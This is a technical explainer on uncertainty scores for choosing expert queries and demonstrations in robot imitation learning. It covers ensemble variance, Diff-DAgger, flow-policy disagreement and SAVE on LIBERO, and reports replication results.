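In the obstacle example from the first section, suppose the expert steers −0.8 in half of the demonstrations and +0.8 in the other half. A policy that always steers at angle a then has an expected squared error of

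½(a − 0.8)² + ½(a + 0.8)² = a² + 0.64

The expected squared error is smallest at a = 0, so with enough demonstrations, every ensemble member trained on it learns to steer at about 0. Their predicted actions all lead into the obstacle, but the variance between them is near zero, so the algorithm does not query the expert.

If each member instead samples one of the two demonstrated actions, any two members differ half the time, and all five agree one time in 16. The average variance of their actions is 0.51, more than twice the 0.22 on the verge. The expert therefore labels the obstacle first, although both actions are right and the members have already learned both. The variance stays as high after retraining, so the algorithm can keep selecting the same state.

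The same demonstrations thus lead to a missed query in one design and a wasted query in the other. The missed query would have helped only by handing control to the expert, who would have steered round the obstacle. Its label would have changed almost nothing, because adding one label of +0.8 to a thousand balanced ones moves the average from 0 to 0.0008.

Having each ensemble member predict a variance as well as an average doesn't solve the problem. Each member would learn an average of 0 and a variance of 0.64, and the decomposition would correctly show that no data are missing. But if the learner drew its action from that Gaussian, it would steer by less than 0.3 in either direction in 29 per cent of cases. The learner needs a policy that can represent two separate peaks. The high predicted variance is still a useful warning that the average action may not be safe.

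### Policies that sample actions from noise

Diffusion and flow policies, such as SmolVLA, can represent several peaks because they build each action from random noise. In a flow policy, as Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, explain, the ideal velocity at each step is

velocity = (expected final action − current point) / remaining time

The expectation is an average over the demonstrated actions that could have led to the current point. At the obstacle, this average is 0 at the start and moves towards −0.8 or +0.8 as the point approaches one side. A perfectly trained policy turns every positive starting number into +0.8 and every negative one into −0.8.

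Two policies that have learned the same distribution therefore have the same velocity everywhere. They give the same action from the same starting number, but if each draws its own, their actions differ half the time. Comparing independent samples measures the spread within each policy as well as the difference between policies. The table shows this for two policies at the obstacle, with mutual information as a measure of how far the learned distributions differ:

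| How often each policy goes right | Average distance between samples | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.8 | 0 bits |
| 50% and 90% | 0.8 | 0.15 bits |
| 0% and 100% | 1.6 | 1 bit |

The distance between samples is the same in the first two rows, although the policies have learned different distributions in only one of them.

Römer and colleagues included this distance as a baseline for velocity-field disagreement, which compares the policies at the same intermediate points. For three large robot policies, they measured each score's rank correlation with failure rates across ten simulated tasks. The correlations were 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12 for the distance between samples, and 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for velocity-field disagreement. Another score, which compared final movements from the same starting noise, had correlations within 0.05 to 0.17 of those for velocity-field disagreement.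 This suggests that independent draws caused much of the sample distance's shortfall, though the scores also differ in other ways.

The learned distributions themselves can differ even with enough data. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained policies on demonstrations balanced across the valid actions, using a method meant to preserve that balance. In one task with four valid options, the policies still chose them 25, 30, 29 and 16 per cent of the time. They succeeded in 93 per cent of runs, so the imbalance did little harm, but an ensemble whose members had different imbalances would disagree.

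Sampling several actions from a single policy and measuring their spread takes less compute. Rao and colleagues used a small model and π₀.₅, a large robot policy, to compare what happens inside such a policy when several actions are valid and when the input is unfamiliar. The samples formed distinct clusters when several actions were valid, but scattered widely when the input was unfamiliar. The clusters appeared mostly around moments of physical contact, such as when the robot had to decide whether to close its gripper. The spread is large in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from it alone whether a label would help.

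Their own score measures how much the path from noise to action bends, and computing it takes only one pass. Its rank correlation with the spread of samples ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across models and benchmarks. The path also bends in both cases, so the score has the same limitation as a guide to labelling, although it may still help predict failures.

### Diff-DAgger

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) argue in *Diff-DAgger* that ensemble variance is the wrong score for diffusion policies. Their example is a robot that can go round a circle clockwise or anticlockwise. The variance between policies was low along either path and high far from both, as it should be. But it was also high where the two paths divide, even though the demonstrations covered that point.

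Their replacement needs only one policy:

1. The policy generates a sequence of actions.
2. A program adds random noise to the sequence, in many versions with different amounts of noise.
3. The network tries to separate the actions from the noise, as it did in training, and its average squared error is the score.
4. The expert takes over if the score exceeds a high quantile of the scores on the training data, usually the 99th percentile, for one or two decisions in a row.

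At the fork, going left and going right both resemble training examples, so either should have a fairly low error. In an unfamiliar state, the network is less likely to have learned to separate the generated actions from noise.

To test whether the score predicts failure, Lee and colleagues trained diffusion policies to succeed in roughly half of their runs, then ran each simulated task 100 times. They recorded whether each method would have called the expert. The ensemble had five members, and all policies received camera images:

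| Task | Ensemble: failures caught | Ensemble: successes left alone | Diff-DAgger: failures caught | Diff-DAgger: successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 81% | 31% | 88% | 77% |
| Pushing a block, one expert | 100% | 11% | 83% | 92% |
| Pushing a block, two experts | 29% | 90% | 100% | 52% |
| Plugging in a charger | 22% | 27% | 68% | 82% |

In the two-expert version, one expert turned the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The ensemble called the expert in only 10 per cent of successful runs and missed 71 per cent of the failures, whereas it should have called too often if disagreement over valid actions triggers needless calls. With a single expert, it called in 89 per cent of successful runs, so conflict between experts can't have caused those false alarms.

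Lee and colleagues suggest that the conflicting demonstrations increased the variance in the training data, which raised the threshold and made the ensemble insensitive. For example, if 5 per cent of training states were forks with a variance of about 0.5, the 99th percentile would also be about 0.5, and a car on the verge with a variance of 0.22 wouldn't trigger a call. In the two-expert test, the threshold was the 90th percentile, so this explanation requires more than a tenth of the training states to have a high variance. This is possible because each policy predicted 32 actions at a time, and the two routes move further apart along the sequence.

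Lee and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 37 per cent for the ensemble on the charger task. This cannot be right, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two rates in the table and must lie between 22 and 27 per cent. Their accuracy for ThriftyDAgger is also outside its possible range.

They then compared the policies each method produced from the same number of expert demonstrations. In the two-expert task, Diff-DAgger's policy succeeded in 79 per cent of runs, the ensemble's in 59 per cent, and behavioural cloning's in 71 per cent. With the charger, the rates were 84, 37 and 49 per cent, in the same order. The ensemble did worse than behavioural cloning in seven of eight simulated comparisons, some of which used exact object positions instead of images. On a real robot, Diff-DAgger succeeded in 16 of 20 runs at stacking and 19 of 20 at loading bread into a toaster, compared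 with 12 and 16 for behavioural cloning.

These results are strong for the loss-based score, but they don't show that it did better because it handles several valid actions. Its largest advantage was with the charger, where a single motion planner provided all the demonstrations. That planner searches randomly, so its routes may have varied too. The score is also based on the policy's own loss, so a wrong action that the policy has firmly learned may get a low loss.

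### Members that fit different noise

With few demonstrations, members trained on squared error steer at angles that vary around 0 at the obstacle, because each averages its own resampled set. Their variance shrinks as labels accumulate, from about 0.06 with ten demonstrations to 0.0006 with a thousand. This disagreement comes from the expert's inconsistency, but it counts as epistemic because more labels reduce it. Those labels are useful where the expert's hand merely shakes around one right angle, but at the obstacle they only bring the members' predictions closer to an average that causes a crash.

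The variance shrinks this way only if the members average the labels of similar states. A large network may be able to fit every label separately instead, because two camera images of an obstacle are never quite identical. Petrazzini and Antonelo trained each of their five policies for 2,000 epochs without early stopping, so that it fitted its own training set.

In the extreme case, each member copies the action from the most similar image in its resampled set. Each image is missing from about 37 per cent of the sets, so two members copy different demonstrations about 54 per cent of the time. Half of those pairs steer in opposite directions. The variance therefore averages about 0.34, whether the expert has provided a hundred demonstrations of the obstacle or a hundred thousand. Real networks fall between averaging and copying, so if the expert is inconsistent, a long training run can leave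 the members disagreeing even as demonstrations are added.

The control device can add to the inconsistency. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) points out that people act on a robot through such a device, which changes the actions that a computer records. The study measures consistency by finding the recorded states nearest to a given state and computing the variance of the actions people took in them.

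An engineer could use the same calculation to check a disputed state. Many close neighbours with conflicting actions would indicate an inconsistent expert or several valid actions, while a lack of close neighbours would indicate missing data. But the study compares only the robot's position, so the calculation would treat two states as the same even if only one contained an obstacle.

### Can the estimates separate the two kinds?

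In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates tend to rise and fall together. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested twelve methods, including ensembles and dropout, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they split the uncertainty with the entropy formula, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method and reached 0.99 for some.

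Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the collection. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an estimate based on how far an image's features lie from the training data and one based on an ordinary network's predictions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) note in *Position* that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates in this benchmark were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement among human annotators.

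In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue that a high correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates doesn't prove that the separation has failed. If rare states are also the noisy ones, two perfect estimates would be correlated. They therefore changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They trained on between 1 and 100 per cent of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate, and gave some images random labels, which should change only the aleatoric one.

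For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both tests, following the amount of data closely and having a correlation of only 0.015 with the effect of label noise. The aleatoric estimate failed, with a correlation of 0.947 with the effect of dataset size. That failure matters less for choosing queries, which relies on the epistemic estimate.

The result was much worse for three networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on a smaller set of images. Their epistemic estimate correlated at 0.985 with the effect of label noise, compared with 0.312 for networks trained from scratch. This is worrying for large robot policies, because engineers usually build ensembles of them by fine-tuning one model.

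De Jong and colleagues also tested a method that, like the formula for steering angles, uses the variance of the members' averages. On smaller datasets, its epistemic estimate had a correlation above 0.72 with the effect of label noise. With the entropy formula, ensembles and dropout separated the two kinds of uncertainty about equally well, with average errors of 0.43 and 0.46, where 0 is perfect. All these tests used classification and measured averages over whole datasets, so it remains uncertain how well the estimates separate the two kinds in a single state of a robot's run.

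### When the ranking is enough

Keller and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble's spread can follow noise more closely than the amount of data. They argue that choosing demonstrations or calling for help may require only the right ranking, not accurate values, but add that the ranking isn't guaranteed to be right.

The obstacle shows how much contamination a ranking can tolerate. Suppose the score is the true disagreement plus a share c of the noise. On the verge, the disagreement is 0.22 and the noise 0.05. At the obstacle, the disagreement is 0 and the noise 0.64. The verge ranks first as long as

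0.22 + 0.05c > 0.64c

which holds for any c below 0.37. A score can therefore include a third of the noise and still put these two states in the right order. But if the disagreement on the verge were only 0.02, the order would reverse once c exceeded about 0.03. Imperfect separation matters most late in training, when few large gaps in the data remain but the expert is as inconsistent as ever.

Noise in the score isn't always a fault when the score is used to decide when to hand over control. If the learner averages left and right, the expert can take over and prevent a crash at the obstacle, even though a label there would teach the learner nothing. The handover doesn't help if the learner samples one of the valid sides, since it would have avoided the obstacle anyway. Keller and colleagues therefore judge a score by how much more often a stronger policy succeeds in the situations it takes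 over. Randomness that affects both policies equally doesn't improve a score's result on this measure, on average.

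## Whether a label helps in an unfamiliar state

Suppose a score contains no noise from the expert and finds exactly the states for which the learner lacks data. The expert's label is still useful only if the learner would fail there, the expert would succeed there, and training on the label improves what the learner does later. The table gives invented success rates, in per cent, for five situations that a car might meet:

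| Situation | Familiar? | Learner | Expert | Learner after the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wheels on the verge | no | 20 | 95 | 70 |
| New billboard beside a straight road | no | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Already spinning on ice | no | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Detour sign too small for the camera to read | no | 50 | 98 | 50 |
| Narrow gate that every demonstration passes | yes | 60 | 98 | 85 |

Disagreement could be high in all of these situations except at the gate, but of the four unfamiliar situations, only the verge is worth a label. The benefit of handing over control depends instead on the gap between the expert and the learner. At the detour sign, the expert adds 48 points to the current run, but the label adds nothing to later runs. At the gate, a label adds 25 points even though the ensemble members agree closely.

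A label's value also depends on how often the learner returns to the state. If the car strays onto the verge in one run out of ten and passes the gate in every run, labels for the verge add 5 points to the average run and labels for the gate add 25.

### Unfamiliar states where nothing goes wrong

Ensemble members can in principle ignore a change that has nothing to do with the action. Keller and colleagues tested how far they do so with two SmolVLA policies trained on ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions to move household objects. They altered the robot's starting situation in 17 ways and measured how often velocity-field disagreement was higher for an altered situation than for an unaltered one from the same task. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Some of the results were:

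| Change | Altered situation scored higher |
|---|---|
| Instruction translated into German | 99% |
| One typing error in a word that names no object | 82% |
| Main camera moved by 4 cm and turned by 6° | 79% |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 69% |
| Another object placed next to the target | 65% |
| Target object 75% hidden from the main camera | 60% |

Disagreement detected the typing error more reliably than the moved target, even though only the moved target changes how the robot should move.

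Across all the changes tested, those that were easier to detect also tended to reduce the learner's success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79 for disagreement and two single-policy scores. But there were large exceptions. Mild camera noise raised some scores without any observed loss of success. Of the changes that the movement-embedding score detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. That score detected rearranged scenes only moderately well, although they reduced success by about 40 points.

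### Familiar states that need precision

Hoque and colleagues argue that novelty does not measure how precisely the robot has to act. They use the term "bottlenecks" for states that demand precision, such as moving a fork close to a person's mouth or placing an object on a shelf without disturbing the things around it. A robot may still fail at a bottleneck after many demonstrations of it, and a large error may be harmless when the gripper is moving through empty space.

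A calculation shows how badly this can mislead a ranking by variance. Suppose the policies' actions scatter around the correct one in a bell curve, and the learner acts on one of them:

| | Open road | Narrow gate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the actions | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Largest harmless error | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Chance of a harmful error | 0.3% | 32% |

The variance at the gate is a hundredth of the variance on the open road, but a harmful error is more than a hundred times as likely at the gate. Dividing each variance by the square of the largest harmless error would rank the gate first, with a score of 1 compared with 0.11 for the open road. An engineer rarely knows the largest harmless error for every state, so ThriftyDAgger estimates the risk of failure from the outcomes of earlier runs.

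If the remaining scatter in a familiar bottleneck comes from noise in the expert's labels, collecting four times as many labels there would halve the standard deviation to 0.01 and reduce the chance of a harmful error to about 5 per cent. But a learner that selects states by variance would request labels for the open road first.

Hoque and colleagues' ring task has two bottlenecks, gripping the ring and fitting it over the peg. ThriftyDAgger marked states as risky when, for example, the ring was wedged against the side of the peg. Hoque and colleagues report requests for novelty at 1.15 per cent of steps and for risk at 0.79 per cent. If they counted each request under only one of these reasons, about four in ten came from states where the ensemble's variance was below its threshold.

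### Mistakes that the expert cannot undo

The expert may do no better than the learner in a state from which recovery is impossible. When a car is spinning on ice, the useful label is for the moment when the learner should have braked, perhaps two seconds earlier, or 60 frames at 30 steps a second. The road still looked ordinary then, so the policies may have agreed to keep their speed. Labelling only the frames with the highest variance would then cover the spin but miss the mistake that caused it. A simple precaution would be to label some frames from before the rise in variance.

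The expert may also be able to recover from a state but unable to label it well. Hoque and colleagues point out that people find it hard to judge the right action in states they would never have reached themselves, unless they can take control and see how the robot responds. The Berkeley students from the first section had trouble labelling even states they had steered through. A person's labels may therefore be least reliable in the states that are most unfamiliar to the learner.

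### Examples that the learner cannot learn from

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found a large group of examples whose correct labels did not help. They studied visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They tested eight ways of choosing which questions to label, including mutual information across dropout passes, with five models and four datasets. The methods did little or no better than random choice, and some did worse.

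To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool of questions with their answers. During training, they repeatedly recorded the probability it gave each correct answer. On the main dataset, VQA-2, this probability stayed low throughout for 25 to 30 per cent of the questions, so the model never learned them.

They looked at random samples of these questions from two datasets, and every question belonged to a recognisable group. Some required the model to read text in the picture, and others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car's bonnet. They call such groups collective outliers. The selection methods picked many of these questions early on, and picked easier ones only when few of the hard ones were left.

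Even a score that perfectly separated noise from missing data would not identify which labels would help. The question "What is on the shelf?" may have several right answers, so uncertainty about it is aleatoric. Uncertainty about "What is the first word on the black car?" looks epistemic because there is only one right answer, but labels don't reduce it if the model cannot read, since it gains almost nothing from being told the answer.

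To test whether the outliers were responsible, Karamcheti and colleagues removed questions that the model had not learned and repeated the selection experiments. With half of the pool removed, the selection methods became up to two or three times as efficient as random choice. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. They chose which questions to remove by multiplying the model's average confidence by how much that confidence varied, and dropping those with the lowest scores. Questions that are always easy for the model also score low, so some of those were probably removed too. Their removal can't explain the advantage, because it should have helped random selection more than the other methods, which already tended to avoid easy questions.

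This is strong evidence for the explanation, but an engineer couldn't use the removal rule directly, because it requires the answers to all the questions. The experiments also used fixed pools of questions, and nobody knows whether outliers are as common among the states that a robot visits. Even a small group of outliers could waste many labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 visited states show the unreadable detour sign and have the highest variance. If the expert labels the 100 states with the highest variance in each round, half of the labels go to signs every time, because labeling them doesn't lower their variance, whereas random selection would use about five labels on them.

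After retraining, an engineer can check whether the learner acts correctly in the states the expert labelled and in similar states held out of training. If a group of states has many labels and the learner still hasn't improved there, further queries in that group are probably a waste. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest a related approach for future work, in which a classifier learns to tell learnable examples from collective outliers and the engineer updates the analysis after each round.

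### Choosing demonstrations with SAVE

The most direct test of the third premise is to collect labels where disagreement is high and measure how much the learner improves. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) did this with a procedure called SAVE in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, the first version of their study of small ensembles. In SAVE, the expert provides whole demonstrations from chosen starting situations rather than single actions in visited states.

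SAVE scores situations by velocity-field disagreement, the difference between the velocities v₁ and v₂ that two flow policies compute from the same intermediate points:

disagreement = average over the steps of s/(1 − s) × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Here s is the progress from pure noise (0) to the finished movement (1). The weight s/(1 − s) is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at the last of the ten steps. If the velocities differ by the same amount throughout, the last step contributes almost half of the total. Römer and colleagues prove that, for continuous steps and under mild conditions, this weighted difference equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' distributions of movements. This divergence measures how far two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Averaged over pairs of policies, it is an approximate upper limit on the mutual information, which measures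 epistemic uncertainty.

One round of SAVE works like this:

1. A program computes the disagreement for every available starting situation in every task.
2. It averages these scores within each task to get a task score U.
3. It draws a task at random, with probability proportional to U^τ.
4. The expert demonstrates that task from the starting situation with the highest disagreement.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has five demonstrations, then trains both policies further on an equal mixture of old and newly collected data.

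The exponent τ controls how strongly the expert's demonstrations are concentrated on uncertain tasks. If two tasks have scores of 4 and 1, the first gets 50 per cent of the demonstrations with τ = 0, 80 per cent with τ = 1 and 97 per cent with τ = 2.5. Averaging over a task also limits the influence of a few strange situations, which could otherwise take up most of the demonstrations.

Römer and colleagues tested SAVE with SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, the ten longest and hardest tasks in the benchmark. The table gives the average number of rounds needed to reach each success rate, over three training seeds. The middle column is for the score based on the spread of the two policies' final movements:

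| Success rate | Random choice | Spread of final movements | Velocity-field disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 45% | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| 55% | not reached | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| 60% | not reached | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Success after 15 rounds | 54.6% | 64.0% | 67.1% |

Velocity-field disagreement reportedly needed at least 22 per cent fewer demonstrations than the other uncertainty scores used in SAVE. Compared with random choice, it matched the success of the last three rounds with 50 per cent fewer demonstrations. A method that chose the most visually varied situations did about as well as random choice. The saving depends on the target success rate. The two scores in the table needed the same number of rounds to reach 40 per cent, but disagreement needed 27 per cent fewer to reach 55 per cent.

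Römer and colleagues tried five values of τ for the uncertainty scores, whereas random choice has no such setting. If they reported the best result for each score, the comparison would slightly favour the scores over random choice, especially with only three seeds.

Most of the gain came from using disagreement to choose tasks. Using it to choose the starting situation within a task, instead of choosing at random, added only a little. The experiment is good evidence that disagreement can identify tasks where demonstrations help, but weaker evidence that it can identify individual situations where they help. Römer and colleagues also warn that some situations may look simple at the start but still be difficult, for instance because the task later involves complicated physical contact.

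### A partial replication

Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same code, the same policy and tasks, and three new seeds. They first trained SmolVLA on 1,437 demonstrations of 30 other tasks and three of the ten target tasks. Seven target tasks therefore had no demonstrations at the start. The learner then requested 75 demonstrations over 15 rounds. Besides the two ensemble scores, they tested the two single-policy scores based on embeddings:

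| How the system chose | Final success | Average success over the 15 rounds | New demonstrations among the 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.7% | 44.5% | 46.3 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 61.9% | 49.2% | 69.3 |
| Spread of final movements | 64.4% | 51.0% | 62.7 |
| Variance from movement embeddings | 61.8% | 48.7% | 75 |
| Variance from vision-language embeddings | 65.7% | 51.2% | 75 |

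All four scores beat random choice in the replication, which supports the main finding. Velocity-field disagreement beat random choice by 7 points, compared with 12.5 in the original study. It did not beat the other ensemble score, so the replication does not support the claimed saving of 22 per cent over other uncertainty scores. The final success rates had standard deviations of 1.8 to 5.1 points between seeds, and Keller and colleagues accept that three seeds cannot establish which score is best.

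Avoiding duplicate requests is another possible reason for the advantage over random choice, as the last column of the table shows. The learner could request demonstrations it already had. Three of the ten tasks were in the original training data, so about 22 of the 75 random requests went to them, and others repeated earlier requests. Selection by single-policy scores never produced a duplicate, because the variance for a situation drops almost to zero once its demonstration is in the data. An engineer could get the same benefit by removing used demonstrations from the list. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate this benefit from that of choosing better new demonstrations.

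Choosing by the spread of final movements produced fewer new demonstrations than choosing by velocity-field disagreement, but the learner ended up slightly better, so the number of new demonstrations doesn't fully explain how well the learners did. Random choice restricted to new demonstrations would have shown how much of the remaining advantage came from the scores.

### What a plain count can do

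A task's number of demonstrations predicted success at least as well as velocity-field disagreement did, with a rank correlation of 0.82 against 0.75. The better single-policy score reached 0.77. For this comparison, Keller and colleagues gave each task an uncertainty of 1/(1 + n), where n is its number of demonstrations in the training data. Each correlation is an average of the results before the first round and after ten rounds of random choice.

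Before the first round, the count's correlation was 0.94. The learner almost always failed on the seven tasks without demonstrations and succeeded in 70 to 88 per cent of runs on the other three. Any score that separated these two groups would have seemed to predict success well. Of the scores tested, those that followed the count most closely also predicted success best.

This partly supports the second premise, that disagreement means missing data. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, disagreement still had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the count. For the spread of movements sampled from a single policy, the correlation was 0.64 before the first round and 0.21 after ten. The spread had apparently been wider on tasks without demonstrations, and this connection weakened once those tasks had demonstrations.

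An engineer who knows which task the robot is doing can count demonstrations without training a second policy. The count doesn't help with a new task or an altered scene, but a score computed from the robot's observations still can. Keller and colleagues did not use the count to choose demonstrations, so we can't tell whether it would have matched the scores in the previous table.

### Measuring whether help would help

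To find out where an expert would do better than the learner, Keller and colleagues used a stronger policy as the expert, another SmolVLA trained on 1,693 demonstrations of all 40 tasks. They ran both policies three times from 500 starting situations, 50 for each target task. The expert succeeded in 78 to 81 per cent of runs. The learner succeeded in 24 per cent before the first round and 47 to 53 per cent after ten rounds of randomly chosen demonstrations.

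Their measure ranks situations by a score and assigns the highest-ranked share to the stronger policy. It plots the overall success rate as that share rises from none to all, and takes the area between this curve and the one expected from assigning situations at random. It then divides that area by the area for a hindsight ranking, which uses the gains the stronger policy actually achieved. The result is 0 on average for a random ranking and 1 for the hindsight ranking.

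For example, suppose the stronger policy would change the success rate by +80, +40, 0 and −20 points in four situations. A score ranks the +40 situation first, then +80, −20 and 0. The overall gains, in percentage points, are:

| Share handed over | Hindsight | This score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 12.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

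The hindsight column exceeds the random column by a total of 42.5, and the score's column exceeds the random column by 27.5, so the score gets 27.5/42.5, or about 0.65. Handing over every situation is worse than handing over half because the stronger policy does harm in one situation.

Keller and colleagues calculated the measure in two ways: for all 500 situations ranked together, and for the situations within each task ranked separately. The results were:

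| Score | All situations, before the first round | All situations, after ten rounds | Within tasks, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Spread of final movements | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Variance from movement embeddings | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Variance from vision-language embeddings | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Over the two stages, velocity-field disagreement averaged 0.48 and the count of demonstrations averaged 0.52. The learner could handle 21 per cent of the situations itself using disagreement, and 32 per cent using the count, before overall success fell more than two points below the stronger policy's.

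Within tasks, disagreement did little better than random choice, partly because of the chance variation between runs mentioned earlier. To see how well a ranking can do despite this variation, Keller and colleagues ranked the situations by the gain they observed in one run of each policy and tested the ranking on the other two runs. This ranking scored only 0.27, and disagreement scored about a quarter of that. Even allowing for the variation, then, disagreement was a poor guide to which situations within a task needed help.

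### Changing the robot's inputs on purpose

The standard starting situations within a LIBERO task are very similar, so a score may have little to detect. Keller and colleagues therefore created larger differences. They trained new learners on all 379 demonstrations of the ten tasks, and stronger policies on the same demonstrations with half of the examples altered. The alterations, such as a reworded instruction or a blank image from the robot's wrist camera, left the correct movements unchanged.

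They then tested both policies on ten starting situations per task, each in its original form and with 12 alterations of the kinds used in training. Within tasks, disagreement and the variance from vision-language embeddings now both scored 0.40, and the variance from movement embeddings scored 0.46. The ranking based on the gains in a single run scored 0.21. Disagreement can therefore identify situations where help is useful, provided the situations differ in ways that matter to the learner.

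The stronger policy's advantage was very uneven:

| Alteration | Learner's success | Stronger policy's success |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 50% |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 13% | 58% |
| Object names replaced by synonyms | 27% | 68% |
| Average over all 12 alterations | 58% | 71% |
| No alteration | 79% | 79% |

The first three alterations account for about 11 of the 13 points of average gain. They were also easy to detect, since disagreement was higher than in an unaltered situation 92 to 100 per cent of the time. The result within tasks was good because the alterations that were easiest to detect included the ones the stronger policy had learned to handle.

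Other alterations show that this connection doesn't always hold. Moving the main camera reduced the success of both policies by similar amounts, so a handover gained little even though disagreement detected the larger camera movement fairly well. Although the stronger policy had trained on images in which something hid the target object from the main camera, it did 9 points worse than the learner in that situation.

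The two policies had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, except that half of the stronger policy's training examples contained an alteration. The stronger policy's success with a blacked-out wrist camera therefore suggests that the learner could improve if it received examples of this kind. Its result with hidden objects suggests that some extra examples bring no benefit. However, an expert labelling a few disputed states would provide far fewer examples than the stronger policy received.

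All of this evidence comes from one policy design in one simulator. The stronger policy stands in for a person, but a person might handle a hidden object easily and find a blank camera image as difficult as the learner does. The stronger policy also had the advantage of training on the same kinds of alteration that the test contained. Keller and colleagues did not measure the effort a handover takes, and they decided on each handover before the run began, so the stronger policy always started from the same position as the learner. A person who takes over mid-run has to continue from wherever the learner left the robot, which may already have knocked the object out of reach.
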